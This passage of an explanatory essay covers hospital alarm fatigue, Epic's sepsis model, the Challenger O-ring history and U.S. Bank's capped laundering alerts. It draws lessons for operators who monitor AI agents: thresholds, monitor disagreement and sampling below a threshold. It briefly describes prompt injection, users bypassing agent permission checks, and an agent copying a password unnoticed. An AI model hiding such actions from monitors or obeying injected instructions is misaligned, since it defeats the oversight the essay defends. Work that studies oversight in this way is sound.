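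Drew and colleagues used a more direct check in San Francisco. They examined all 4,361 alarms in the month of their study for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a moderately fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. About 95% were false, none was associated with an emergency call for resuscitation, and guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm. The hospital then turned the alarm into a silent message, which it expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. An operator of AI agents could likewise review a month of the alerts that a new threshold would remove before adopting it.

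Both hospitals were trying to reduce alarm fatigue, but they disagreed about this alarm. The Boston hospital made it a crisis alarm so that nurses would be sure to see it, while Drew and colleagues saw no reason to interrupt nurses for a rhythm that patients tolerate well.

Making a monitor wait a few seconds before it sounds can also remove many brief, harmless alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns lasted 30 seconds or less. But a delay can be too long. In the San Francisco data, all 12 episodes of ventricular tachycardia that lasted 30 seconds were life-threatening, so a monitor that waited that long would have sounded only after the patient was in cardiac arrest. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for this rhythm and still caught all 12 episodes.

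Reducing the number of alarms doesn't always reduce alarm fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, new default settings in an intensive care unit cut the targeted alarms by 24%. Nurses also received training, but their attitudes to alarms and their alarm fatigue did not improve. They may not notice a cut of this size when a bed still produces well over 100 alarms a day, though the pilot did not test larger cuts.

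### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

The Boston and San Francisco hospitals reduced alarm noise while still monitoring for dangerous heart rhythms. Other hospitals have switched alerts off altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable sensors, found that 30 of 48 studies of alerting reported mainly negative effects. In some of these studies, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses.

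The University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI model that warned of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with antibiotics can save the patient's life. The model, from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, used the data in each patient's record to calculate a score every 15 minutes. A score of 6 or more set off an alert.

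The alerts increased when Covid-19 reached American hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first Covid patient, counting at most one alert per patient per day:

| Across 24 hospitals | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
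| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. Their absence alone could have raised the share of patients with an alert to 14% at most. That assumes none of them would have triggered an alert, which leaves 953 alerts among 6,634 people. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, from false alerts on Covid patients, or from both.

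Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The hospital's committee for clinical AI took the model out of use, a decision that Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe in a letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They call the alerts spurious and blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. Before the pandemic, a fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever because of a virus.

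Wong and colleagues were more cautious about whether the alerts were wrong. They did not test the model's accuracy, and they pointed out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. Covid patients were often gravely ill, so some alerts may have correctly identified people in danger, but hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert assumed a bacterial infection. An alert can become less useful if the monitor gets worse, staff have less time, or the planned response no longer fits the problem. All three may have happened at Michigan, and the committee could not tell from the rise in alerts which mattered most.

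### What the hospital gave up

A later study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 38,455 stays at the same hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

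Recall was thus 33%. The remaining 843 sepsis cases made up about 12% of the stays with an alert, which was the model's precision. The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's result was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

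Some of the correct alerts added little because doctors were already treating the patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time. In an average week, the model flagged about 153 stays. About 19 involved sepsis, and in about four of those, the alert might have helped a patient who would otherwise have been treated late.

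Epic disputed the findings. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company replied that the researchers had used a low threshold. A low threshold could explain many of the false alarms but not the missed cases, because a higher one would have missed more patients. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

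The University of Michigan's later *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before the patient received tests or treatment. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected an infection. An AI monitor could likewise look better than it is if it scored an agent's action partly on signs that a person had already started to investigate.

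The hospital therefore probably lost less by switching the model off than the model's purpose would suggest. Still, a warning that could have helped four patients a week has some value, and sepsis alerts in general may save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where emergency departments used such alerts. Those studies covered many systems, and a department that introduces an alert may also improve its care in other ways, so the result is weak evidence of how useful this particular model was.

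Michigan's decision process was better than its evidence. Nurses reported a problem, a committee with authority over the model acted on the reports, and its members and colleagues later published what had happened. That is very different from a nurse quietly turning down an alarm's volume. But the published accounts do not count the sepsis cases the model would have caught while it was off, and the study showing how poorly the model had performed came out more than a year later. The hospital could have measured the model's recall before the pandemic, when it had more time, and the committee would then have known how little protection it was giving up.

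### The second version

Michigan later turned the old model's alerts back on, and was using them when it introduced a new version in late 2024. Epic had released this second version in 2022. It uses a different prediction method and can be adjusted to each hospital's own patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

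Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. At each one, the old model kept calculating scores silently after the new one took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new model did better at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It did only slightly worse on data from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

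Staff would still have to deal with many false alerts. The researchers chose a threshold for each health system that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold | Precision per visit | Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
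| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The second-to-last column, precision per visit, counts each patient once and treats the alert as correct even if sepsis begins days later. The final column counts every score above the threshold and shows how often sepsis followed within 12 hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. Many researchers evaluate sepsis models only patient by patient or in other incomplete ways, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

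A threshold score of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while at Emory a threshold of 37 caught the same share. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get very different results. A company that moves a monitor from one AI agent to another has the same reason to measure its performance again before relying on the old threshold.

Recall at Michigan was also below 60% in practice. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time, who made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the model's recall to about 42%. A monitor's dashboard figure can be inflated in the same way if it leaves out actions the monitor never had a chance to score.

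The accuracy figures may also be too high because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and could then be counted as correct because of them. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not test whether the alerts reduced deaths.

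They recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients and silence repeated alerts. In their simulation, an eight-hour pause after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. The pause also adds a risk. If a tired nurse dismisses the first alert without properly examining the patient, the software will give no second warning for eight hours.

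## The Space Shuttle's O-rings and the idea of normalized deviance

Hospital staff get more alarms than they can examine, but NASA's engineers had one recurring warning sign, damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. They studied it for more than four years while the agency kept flying. On 28 January 1986, one of these joints failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. All seven people on board died.

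The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, reconstructed the history of the O-ring seals in its 1986 report. The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew her idea of the normalization of deviance from the same records, but she disagreed with the commission about why NASA kept flying. The term now appears in arguments about AI agents.

### A seal that was not supposed to burn

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between the cases, with the second as a backup for the first. Putty inside the joint was meant to keep hot gas away from both. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings.

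In a pressure test in 1977, the joint bent open slightly when it should have closed, which could keep the second ring from sealing it. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed, and a 1979 memo from Marshall called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". NASA kept the design but used larger rings and a tighter fit. It considered this sufficient because the boosters had passed seven test firings on the ground.

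An O-ring was first damaged in flight on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, when gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a main O-ring. The joint still held, and Thiokol plausibly attributed the damage to a jet of gas that had come through small holes in the putty. The company began testing better ways to apply the putty. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and senior managers did not hear of it at their review before the next flight.

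By December 1982, further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part without a reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. They had some grounds for confidence, because the Air Force's Titan rocket had a similar joint with only one O-ring, and more than a thousand of those joints had flown without a failure. But Titan's insulation fitted more tightly, so its O-ring was not designed to bear the main force of the gas.

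### Setting a limit, then passing it

After a flight in February 1984 damaged rings in two joints, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Marshall concluded that erosion was no reason to delay launches, so NASA now accepted some erosion even though the rings were not supposed to erode. The limit seemed comfortable because the worst damage in a joint between cases was still the 0.053 inches from 1981, but the predicted maximum was only about 5% below the tested depth.

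One of the shuttle's safety checks was making the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked, and the air could blow holes in the putty. NASA had raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch because at lower pressures the putty could hide a faulty ring. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between cases, but more than half of the flights after the change did. Both Thiokol and NASA understood the connection, but without the higher pressure they could not be sure that the main ring sealed.

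In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Gas leaked past the main O-ring in two joints between cases, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable" because the second ring had held. Thiokol's 18-page analysis reached headquarters as a single chart that did not mention temperature.

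Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

After a flight in April 1985, engineers took apart the joint between one booster and its nozzle and found that the main ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the second ring had burned too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July with a launch constraint, a formal hold meant to last until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

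Mulloy reasoned that the ring must have been faulty from the start. The check on that joint had used only 100 pounds per square inch, and he expected the higher pressure to expose any similar fault. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, questioned this reasoning at the hearings. She pointed out that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had been so wrong, NASA should also have doubted its analysis of the joints between cases.

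In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the fault had not been corrected. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who had written in favour of closing it, told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". One commissioner suspected that somebody simply no longer wanted to review the problem before every flight. The system listed the problem as closed by the time Challenger flew. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

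### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the range in which shuttles had already flown. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature rule for the joints and had flown 24 times without one.

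The managers also had technical arguments. Gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Rings had sealed at 30°F in two tests, though not in an actual joint. The company had also found that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued most strongly against the launch, could not quantify his concern when Marshall asked him to.

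Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting, but a senior manager asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat", and the company changed its recommendation. Lund later testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", although contractors normally had to prove that they were ready. Mulloy and his superior did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about the dispute.

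The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. The group compared temperatures only for flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. The Commission later included the flights without damage. Joints between cases had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Damage to nozzle joints was common in warm weather too, so the full record showed a less clear link with temperature than these figures suggest. Neither NASA nor Thiokol made this comparison before the launch, when the joints were at 31°F.

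Past success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If every launch had carried a one-in-25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successful launches in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96²⁴). The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one round is no reason to lower your standards for the next.

### Vaughan's explanation

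Vaughan began her research expecting to write about misconduct, but changed her mind after months of reading the Commission's hearings. In an interview with Davies (1996), *Risk in the rules*, she said that what she had thought "were violations" were "completely consistent with NASA rules". A waiver at NASA was a formal procedure for accepting a risk, with written reasons and signatures, though the word sounds to an outsider like permission to ignore a rule.

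Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argues that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. In her account, the same sequence kept recurring: a sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next sign of danger, engineers compared the damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original expectation of no damage. As a result, nobody had to decide in one step that it was acceptable for a seal designed never to burn to lose almost a tenth of an inch.

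Engineers as well as managers took part in this process. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, by which he meant conditions within the range of past flights. He objected on the last night because the cold was outside that range. His objection was correct, but he based it on the standard that had developed over the previous flights.

Vaughan also thinks outsiders misjudge how engineers work on a new machine. She told Davies that no test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle in flight, so NASA expected problems and learned from each mission. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a profile in Columbia University's alumni magazine, adds that engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so they could only inspect them afterwards, work out what had gone wrong and try to fix it. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle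 kept coming back.

However, the claim that everyone followed the rules is too strong. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and it didn't. Marshall also failed to log the 1981 damage, although it logged other problems found after flights. Normalization might explain why Marshall didn't report the constraints, since people may stop reporting something they no longer think of as abnormal. It doesn't explain why Marshall failed to log the 1981 damage, which was new at the time.

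### Pressure and power

The Commission put more blame on managers. Its chapter on pressures on the system describes how NASA flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990, without the staff or spare parts to support that many flights. The Commission concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol reversed its advice at Marshall's urging, in order to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission held that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

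There is good evidence that the programme as a whole was under pressure, but it is harder to show that the schedule decided any particular waiver. The managers gave technical reasons at the time, and some of these persuaded engineers too. Thiokol's most senior manager on the call said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, but he had an obvious motive to say so, and Lund's testimony suggests the remarks did affect the outcome.

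The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his theory that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, criticised Vaughan's account in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*. He thought her explanation substituted culture for power. In his view, engineers recognised the danger and managers used their authority to overrule them.

Perrow's reading fits the final night better than Vaughan's. Thiokol's engineers had not accepted a launch in such cold, and the decision changed only when their managers took it over. But the managers would have had no flight to approve if NASA had grounded the shuttle in 1984 or 1985, and power is a weaker explanation for why NASA kept flying it in those years. Some engineers wanted a redesign, but others, including Boisjoly, supported continued flights while they looked for a solution. One Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, came to believe the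 company should stop shipping boosters. He told his colleagues but, he admitted to the Commission, "not to the right people".

The two explanations call for different remedies. Outside reviewers who still remember the original standard could help a group that has gradually changed its idea of normal. But these reviewers would be of little use if managers could overrule them as easily as they overruled Thiokol's engineers.

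### Columbia

In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and all seven of its crew. A piece of foam insulation had broken off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and the damage caused the shuttle to break apart on its return to Earth.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam strikes had a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it on many earlier flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, and managers came to regard the damage as something to repair between flights more than a threat to the crew. In both cases, NASA started with a standard under which the problem should never occur, then used safe returns as evidence for a looser one.

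This is good evidence that the pattern recurred, but it is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory. She contributed to the investigation, so the board knew her explanation when it wrote its own. The board's report echoed the findings on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine. Both accidents also happened in the same agency, and investigators studied them because they ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often organisations accept a strange result and turn out to be right.

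### The same process in an AI monitor

An operator of AI agents could normalise a rise in how often its monitors disagree. Suppose the invented company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them unsafe, and the rate of disagreement rises from 2% to 8%. A team reads a random 200 of the day's 8,000 disagreements and finds nothing harmful. It concludes that a recent model update has changed the agents' style, and makes 8% the new baseline.

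Each of these steps is sensible, but the sample is too small to support the conclusion. Even if all 20 unsafe actions were among the disagreements, only one disagreement in 400 would involve an unsafe action, and a random sample of 200 would have about a 61% chance of including none. The team has learned that most disagreements are harmless, which was probably also true when the figure was 2%.

The new baseline then hides later changes. If the dashboard compares each month only with the one before and warns of rises above 20%, disagreement could grow by 12% a month, from 2% to nearly 8% in a year, without setting off a warning. Keeping the original 2% on the dashboard would make the rise visible. A column in NASA's reviews stating that the design expected no erosion would have done the same.

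The team could also write down what result would prove its explanation wrong. NASA had such a limit, because Thiokol had predicted that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. When erosion reached 0.171 inches, NASA found a new explanation and kept flying. A limit protects an operator only if exceeding it forces a stop, or at least moves the decision to someone who did not set the limit.

The temperature analysis suggests that the team also needs to study the actions on which its monitors agree. If it studies only the disagreements, it may find no pattern, just as NASA's managers found none among the damaged flights. Comparing the two groups might show, for example, that disagreement is far more common when agents use a certain tool, even if most uses of that tool are harmless.

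In some ways AI operators are better placed than NASA was. NASA had only 24 flights to learn from and could not launch a deliberately faulty shuttle. The invented company sees more actions in an hour than NASA saw launches in the whole programme, and it can plant known bad actions to test its monitors. But NASA recovered and inspected the boosters after all but one of those 24 flights. A company may never find out that an agent copied a password, so it can wrongly conclude that its agents have done no harm.

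### Is the AI industry normalising deviance?

Security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the AI industry risks repeating the failures behind the Challenger disaster. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. He considers these models unreliable and argues that their output should not be trusted without security controls. He thinks companies are mistaking the absence of successful attacks for proof that their systems are secure.

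His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes widely about AI, discussed the essay that December. He had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection while no case of serious economic harm had made headlines.

A lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that the 24 successful shuttle launches before Challenger were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. It is also weak evidence of hidden danger, because a harmless technology would have the same record. The comparison with Challenger shows why a good record should not reassure operators, but they can't use it to estimate how likely a disaster is.

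Other parts of the analogy have more support. AI companies are under commercial pressure to deploy quickly, and participants in the US standards agency's workshops named competition as an obstacle to oversight. Anthropic also reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed. But this figure doesn't show that those users once saw the agent's requests as warnings and gradually stopped doing so. Some may have distrusted the checks from the start, and others may run their agents in isolated systems where a mistake can do little damage.

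Rehberger's definition is also broader than Vaughan's. In her sense, normalization starts with a standard that a group holds and then loosens by explaining away one exception after another. At NASA, the standard was that O-rings should never burn. Many companies that deploy agents may never have set an equivalent standard, such as a rate of monitor disagreement above which they would stop. If they trusted their agents too much from the first day, the problem is serious, but fixing it means setting a standard rather than restoring one.

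The gradual loosening has the least public evidence of any part of the analogy. Vaughan could document it at NASA because she had years of flight reviews and about 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts, in which engineers and managers recorded what they expected, what they found and why they accepted it. Few AI companies have published anything comparable about their monitors, though the alerts before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 offer a partial record.

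## U.S. Bank's transaction alerts: thresholds set by the number of staff

U.S. Bank left a much fuller record of how it relaxed its monitors. For years the bank, the fifth-largest in the United States, limited its alerts about possible money laundering to the number its investigators could handle. Its staff checked samples of the cases just below the cutoff for an alert and found that the bank should have reported many of them to the authorities, but the bank then stopped checking.

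The record became public in February 2018, when the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, settled criminal charges and accepted a Department of Justice statement of facts as true. The statement quotes internal memos and emails. A parallel settlement with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) barred the bank from publicly contradicting its admissions, so the bank's explanations are mostly the reasons staff wrote down at the time.

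### From a transaction to a report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, an American bank must report transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from a crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, normally within 30 days of detecting the activity. Law enforcement agencies use the reports to open cases and trace money.

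From 2004, U.S. Bank used software called SearchSpace to find suspicious transactions. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) in the civil case describes how it worked. A tool called the Security Blanket scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer. Every month, it added up the scores for each account or customer and raised alerts on those with the highest totals. The bank also ran Queries, rules that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator examined the account behind an alert and decided whether to file a report. Many unusual transactions are innocent. For example, someone who sells a house may receive more money in a day than in the previous ten years.

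### A fixed number of alerts

U.S. Bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, as the software's vendor had recommended. A bank can instead pick a score that corresponds to a certain level of risk and investigate every account above it.

A cap like this can raise the threshold without anyone deciding to. Suppose the bank caps alerts at 500, and in January 500 accounts score above 80. By June, a new laundering scheme has pushed 900 accounts above 80. With a fixed threshold of 80, alerts would rise to 900, and managers would see from the growing backlog that something had changed. With the cap, the bank still gets 500 alerts, and 400 accounts with scores high enough to set off an alert in January no longer set one off.

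U.S. Bank also lowered the cap from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank itself grew. The "tuning committee" that made these decisions usually wrote in its memoranda that the bank wanted investigators to concentrate on Queries, which were more likely to detect suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the six of its 22 Queries that usually produced the most alerts, and the committee gave no reason for those limits in its minutes.

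Another rule stopped Queries from raising a new alert on any account that had already triggered one in the past 90 days. It applied no matter how suspicious the new activity looked, and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a review of just three Queries in 2013 concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The eight-hour pause that researchers simulated for sepsis alerts also risks suppressing useful alerts, though for a shorter time.

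For some Queries about wire transfers, staff used an unwritten "triage" process to choose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers set off alerts for wire activity, though the count may include duplicates. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

### Warnings from staff and the regulator

The bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired some of them away. Staff wrote as early as 2005 that the alert limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels", and called this a risk.

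In December 2009, the bank's anti-money laundering officer sent a memo to the chief compliance officer, his superior. He projected that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports that year than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, while its staff had grown by only 15.6%. He described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

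The same officer also declined to add new alerts for lack of staff. In July 2010, employees proposed a system for tracking subpoenas and other legal demands about customers, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. He replied that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them". He could see that the bank was investigating too little, but he had to run the programme with the people he had.

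An examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that showed monthly alert targets and results of the below-threshold testing. But bank officials did not disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts.

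### Sampling just below the threshold

From at least 2007, the bank used what it called below-threshold testing to check whether the caps on its Queries were causing it to miss activity that it should have reported. Staff sampled cases that had just missed the limit, and investigators reviewed them to see whether the threshold should change. An operator of AI agents could do the same with actions that score just under a monitor's threshold.

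The share of sampled cases that lead to a report shows what the bank would gain by lowering the threshold slightly. Sampling only requires investigators to review cases just below the threshold. Measuring recall would be much harder, because the bank would need to know how many suspicious accounts it had in total. If many of the sampled cases lead to reports, the bank is leaving valuable work undone, but if almost none do, investigators can probably spend their time better elsewhere.

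By October 2009, staff had tested 47 cases that missed the threshold by less than 10%, and 17 of them had led to a report. The anti-money laundering officer put this share at 26% in his memo, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The sample was small, but if staff chose the cases at random, the true share was probably between 24% and 50%. The officer warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should investigate more alerts, and he called an increase "imminent and necessary".

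Later results were at least as bad. In November 2011, the employee who ran the testing told him that the share of extra investigations that would have produced a report had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year on the four Queries tested. FinCEN puts the overall average at 50%.

These shares apply only to cases near the threshold. Accounts with much lower scores should be less suspicious, so the bank could not assume that half of everything it ignored was reportable. It also could not work out from one round of sampling how far to lower the threshold. It would have had to lower the threshold a little, investigate the extra cases, sample again below the new threshold, and repeat these steps until further alerts produced too few reports to justify the work.

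According to the Department of Justice, the testing covered Queries but not the Security Blanket, whose cap the bank had cut by two thirds.

Members of the tuning committee wanted lower thresholds, but the bank had nobody to investigate the additional alerts. In about April 2012, it stopped the testing. The reason recorded in the minutes was that a "majority" of the customers with reportable activity below the threshold would eventually exceed it, and investigators would then review them as part of their normal work.

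The evidence did not support this explanation. The employee who devised it acknowledged that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had moved above the threshold. It also did not account for the delay, during which a customer could keep laundering money. The employee had suggested it, in a message that ended with "just sayin", as an argument the bank could make for reconsidering the testing.

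U.S. Bancorp has since accepted that the main reason was that the testing kept finding reportable cases, which the bank wasn't dealing with because it lacked the staff. The employee who wrote the minutes deliberately left this out, partly because the OCC could ask to see them.

Stopping the tests can't have saved much work, because staff had tested only 47 cases by October 2009, while the bank reviewed 500 Security Blanket alerts each month. Stopping them mainly let the bank avoid further evidence that its caps were too low, which it would have had to act on or explain to a regulator.

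A new anti-money laundering officer who arrived in July 2012 soon ordered the bank to end the cap on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the cap with fixed score thresholds, but it chose scores that would produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. This was a slight improvement, since alerts could now rise if customers' activity became more suspicious. But anyone who saw only the new thresholds could have mistaken them for a judgment about risk.

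Threshold creep is usually hard to prove, because an organisation can give a technical reason for each change, as NASA did for its waivers, and may never measure what it misses. At U.S. Bank, however, staff wrote down that staffing determined the limits, the tuning committee documented the cuts, and testing showed what the bank was missing just below the limits on some of its Queries. The bank's records also show that it ended that testing and invented a reason for doing so.

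Between 2007 and 2012, the bank's conduct was worse than ordinary threshold creep, because it knew from its own tests that it was missing reportable activity. The conduct also doesn't fit Vaughan's account of normalized deviance well, because at least some of the staff never came to see the caps as normal. In 2013, the bank's new compliance officials listed alert caps among the programme's weaknesses in a draft presentation for the chief executive. The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references. That official's power explains the removal better than a gradual change in what people considered acceptable.

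### What the caps had hidden

In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts. The bank hired outside lawyers that June to investigate, and it removed the caps on Queries the same year. As OCC (2018) explains, a consent order in 2015 then required the bank to go back over past transactions. This review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. FinCEN breaks the late reports down as follows:

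| Subject of the review | Period covered | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries, in a separate review | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

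FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports to suppressed alerts, the sum of the 987 and the 541. However, the 541 concern a period after the bank had lifted its caps, and FinCEN does not explain how alerts were still being suppressed. The 987 figure is therefore the safer estimate of how many late reports the caps caused in the periods reviewed. Most of the other late reports had different causes. For example, the bank's software had never monitored Western Union transfers by people without an account.

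The review covered only part of the time the caps were in force, so the total of missed reports was almost certainly higher. A consultant the bank hired in 2014 looked at an earlier period. According to the Department of Justice, the consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket cap at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500.

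The consultant also did its own below-threshold sampling. Of 68 accounts that had missed the limits on Queries in 2013, it could not find a reasonable explanation for the activity in 26, or 38%. For the Security Blanket, which the bank's own tests had left out, the figure was 21 of 97 accounts, or 22%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the bank's earlier results, because an unexplained account doesn't always lead to a report. Still, they support the earlier finding that the limits were hiding a lot of suspicious activity.

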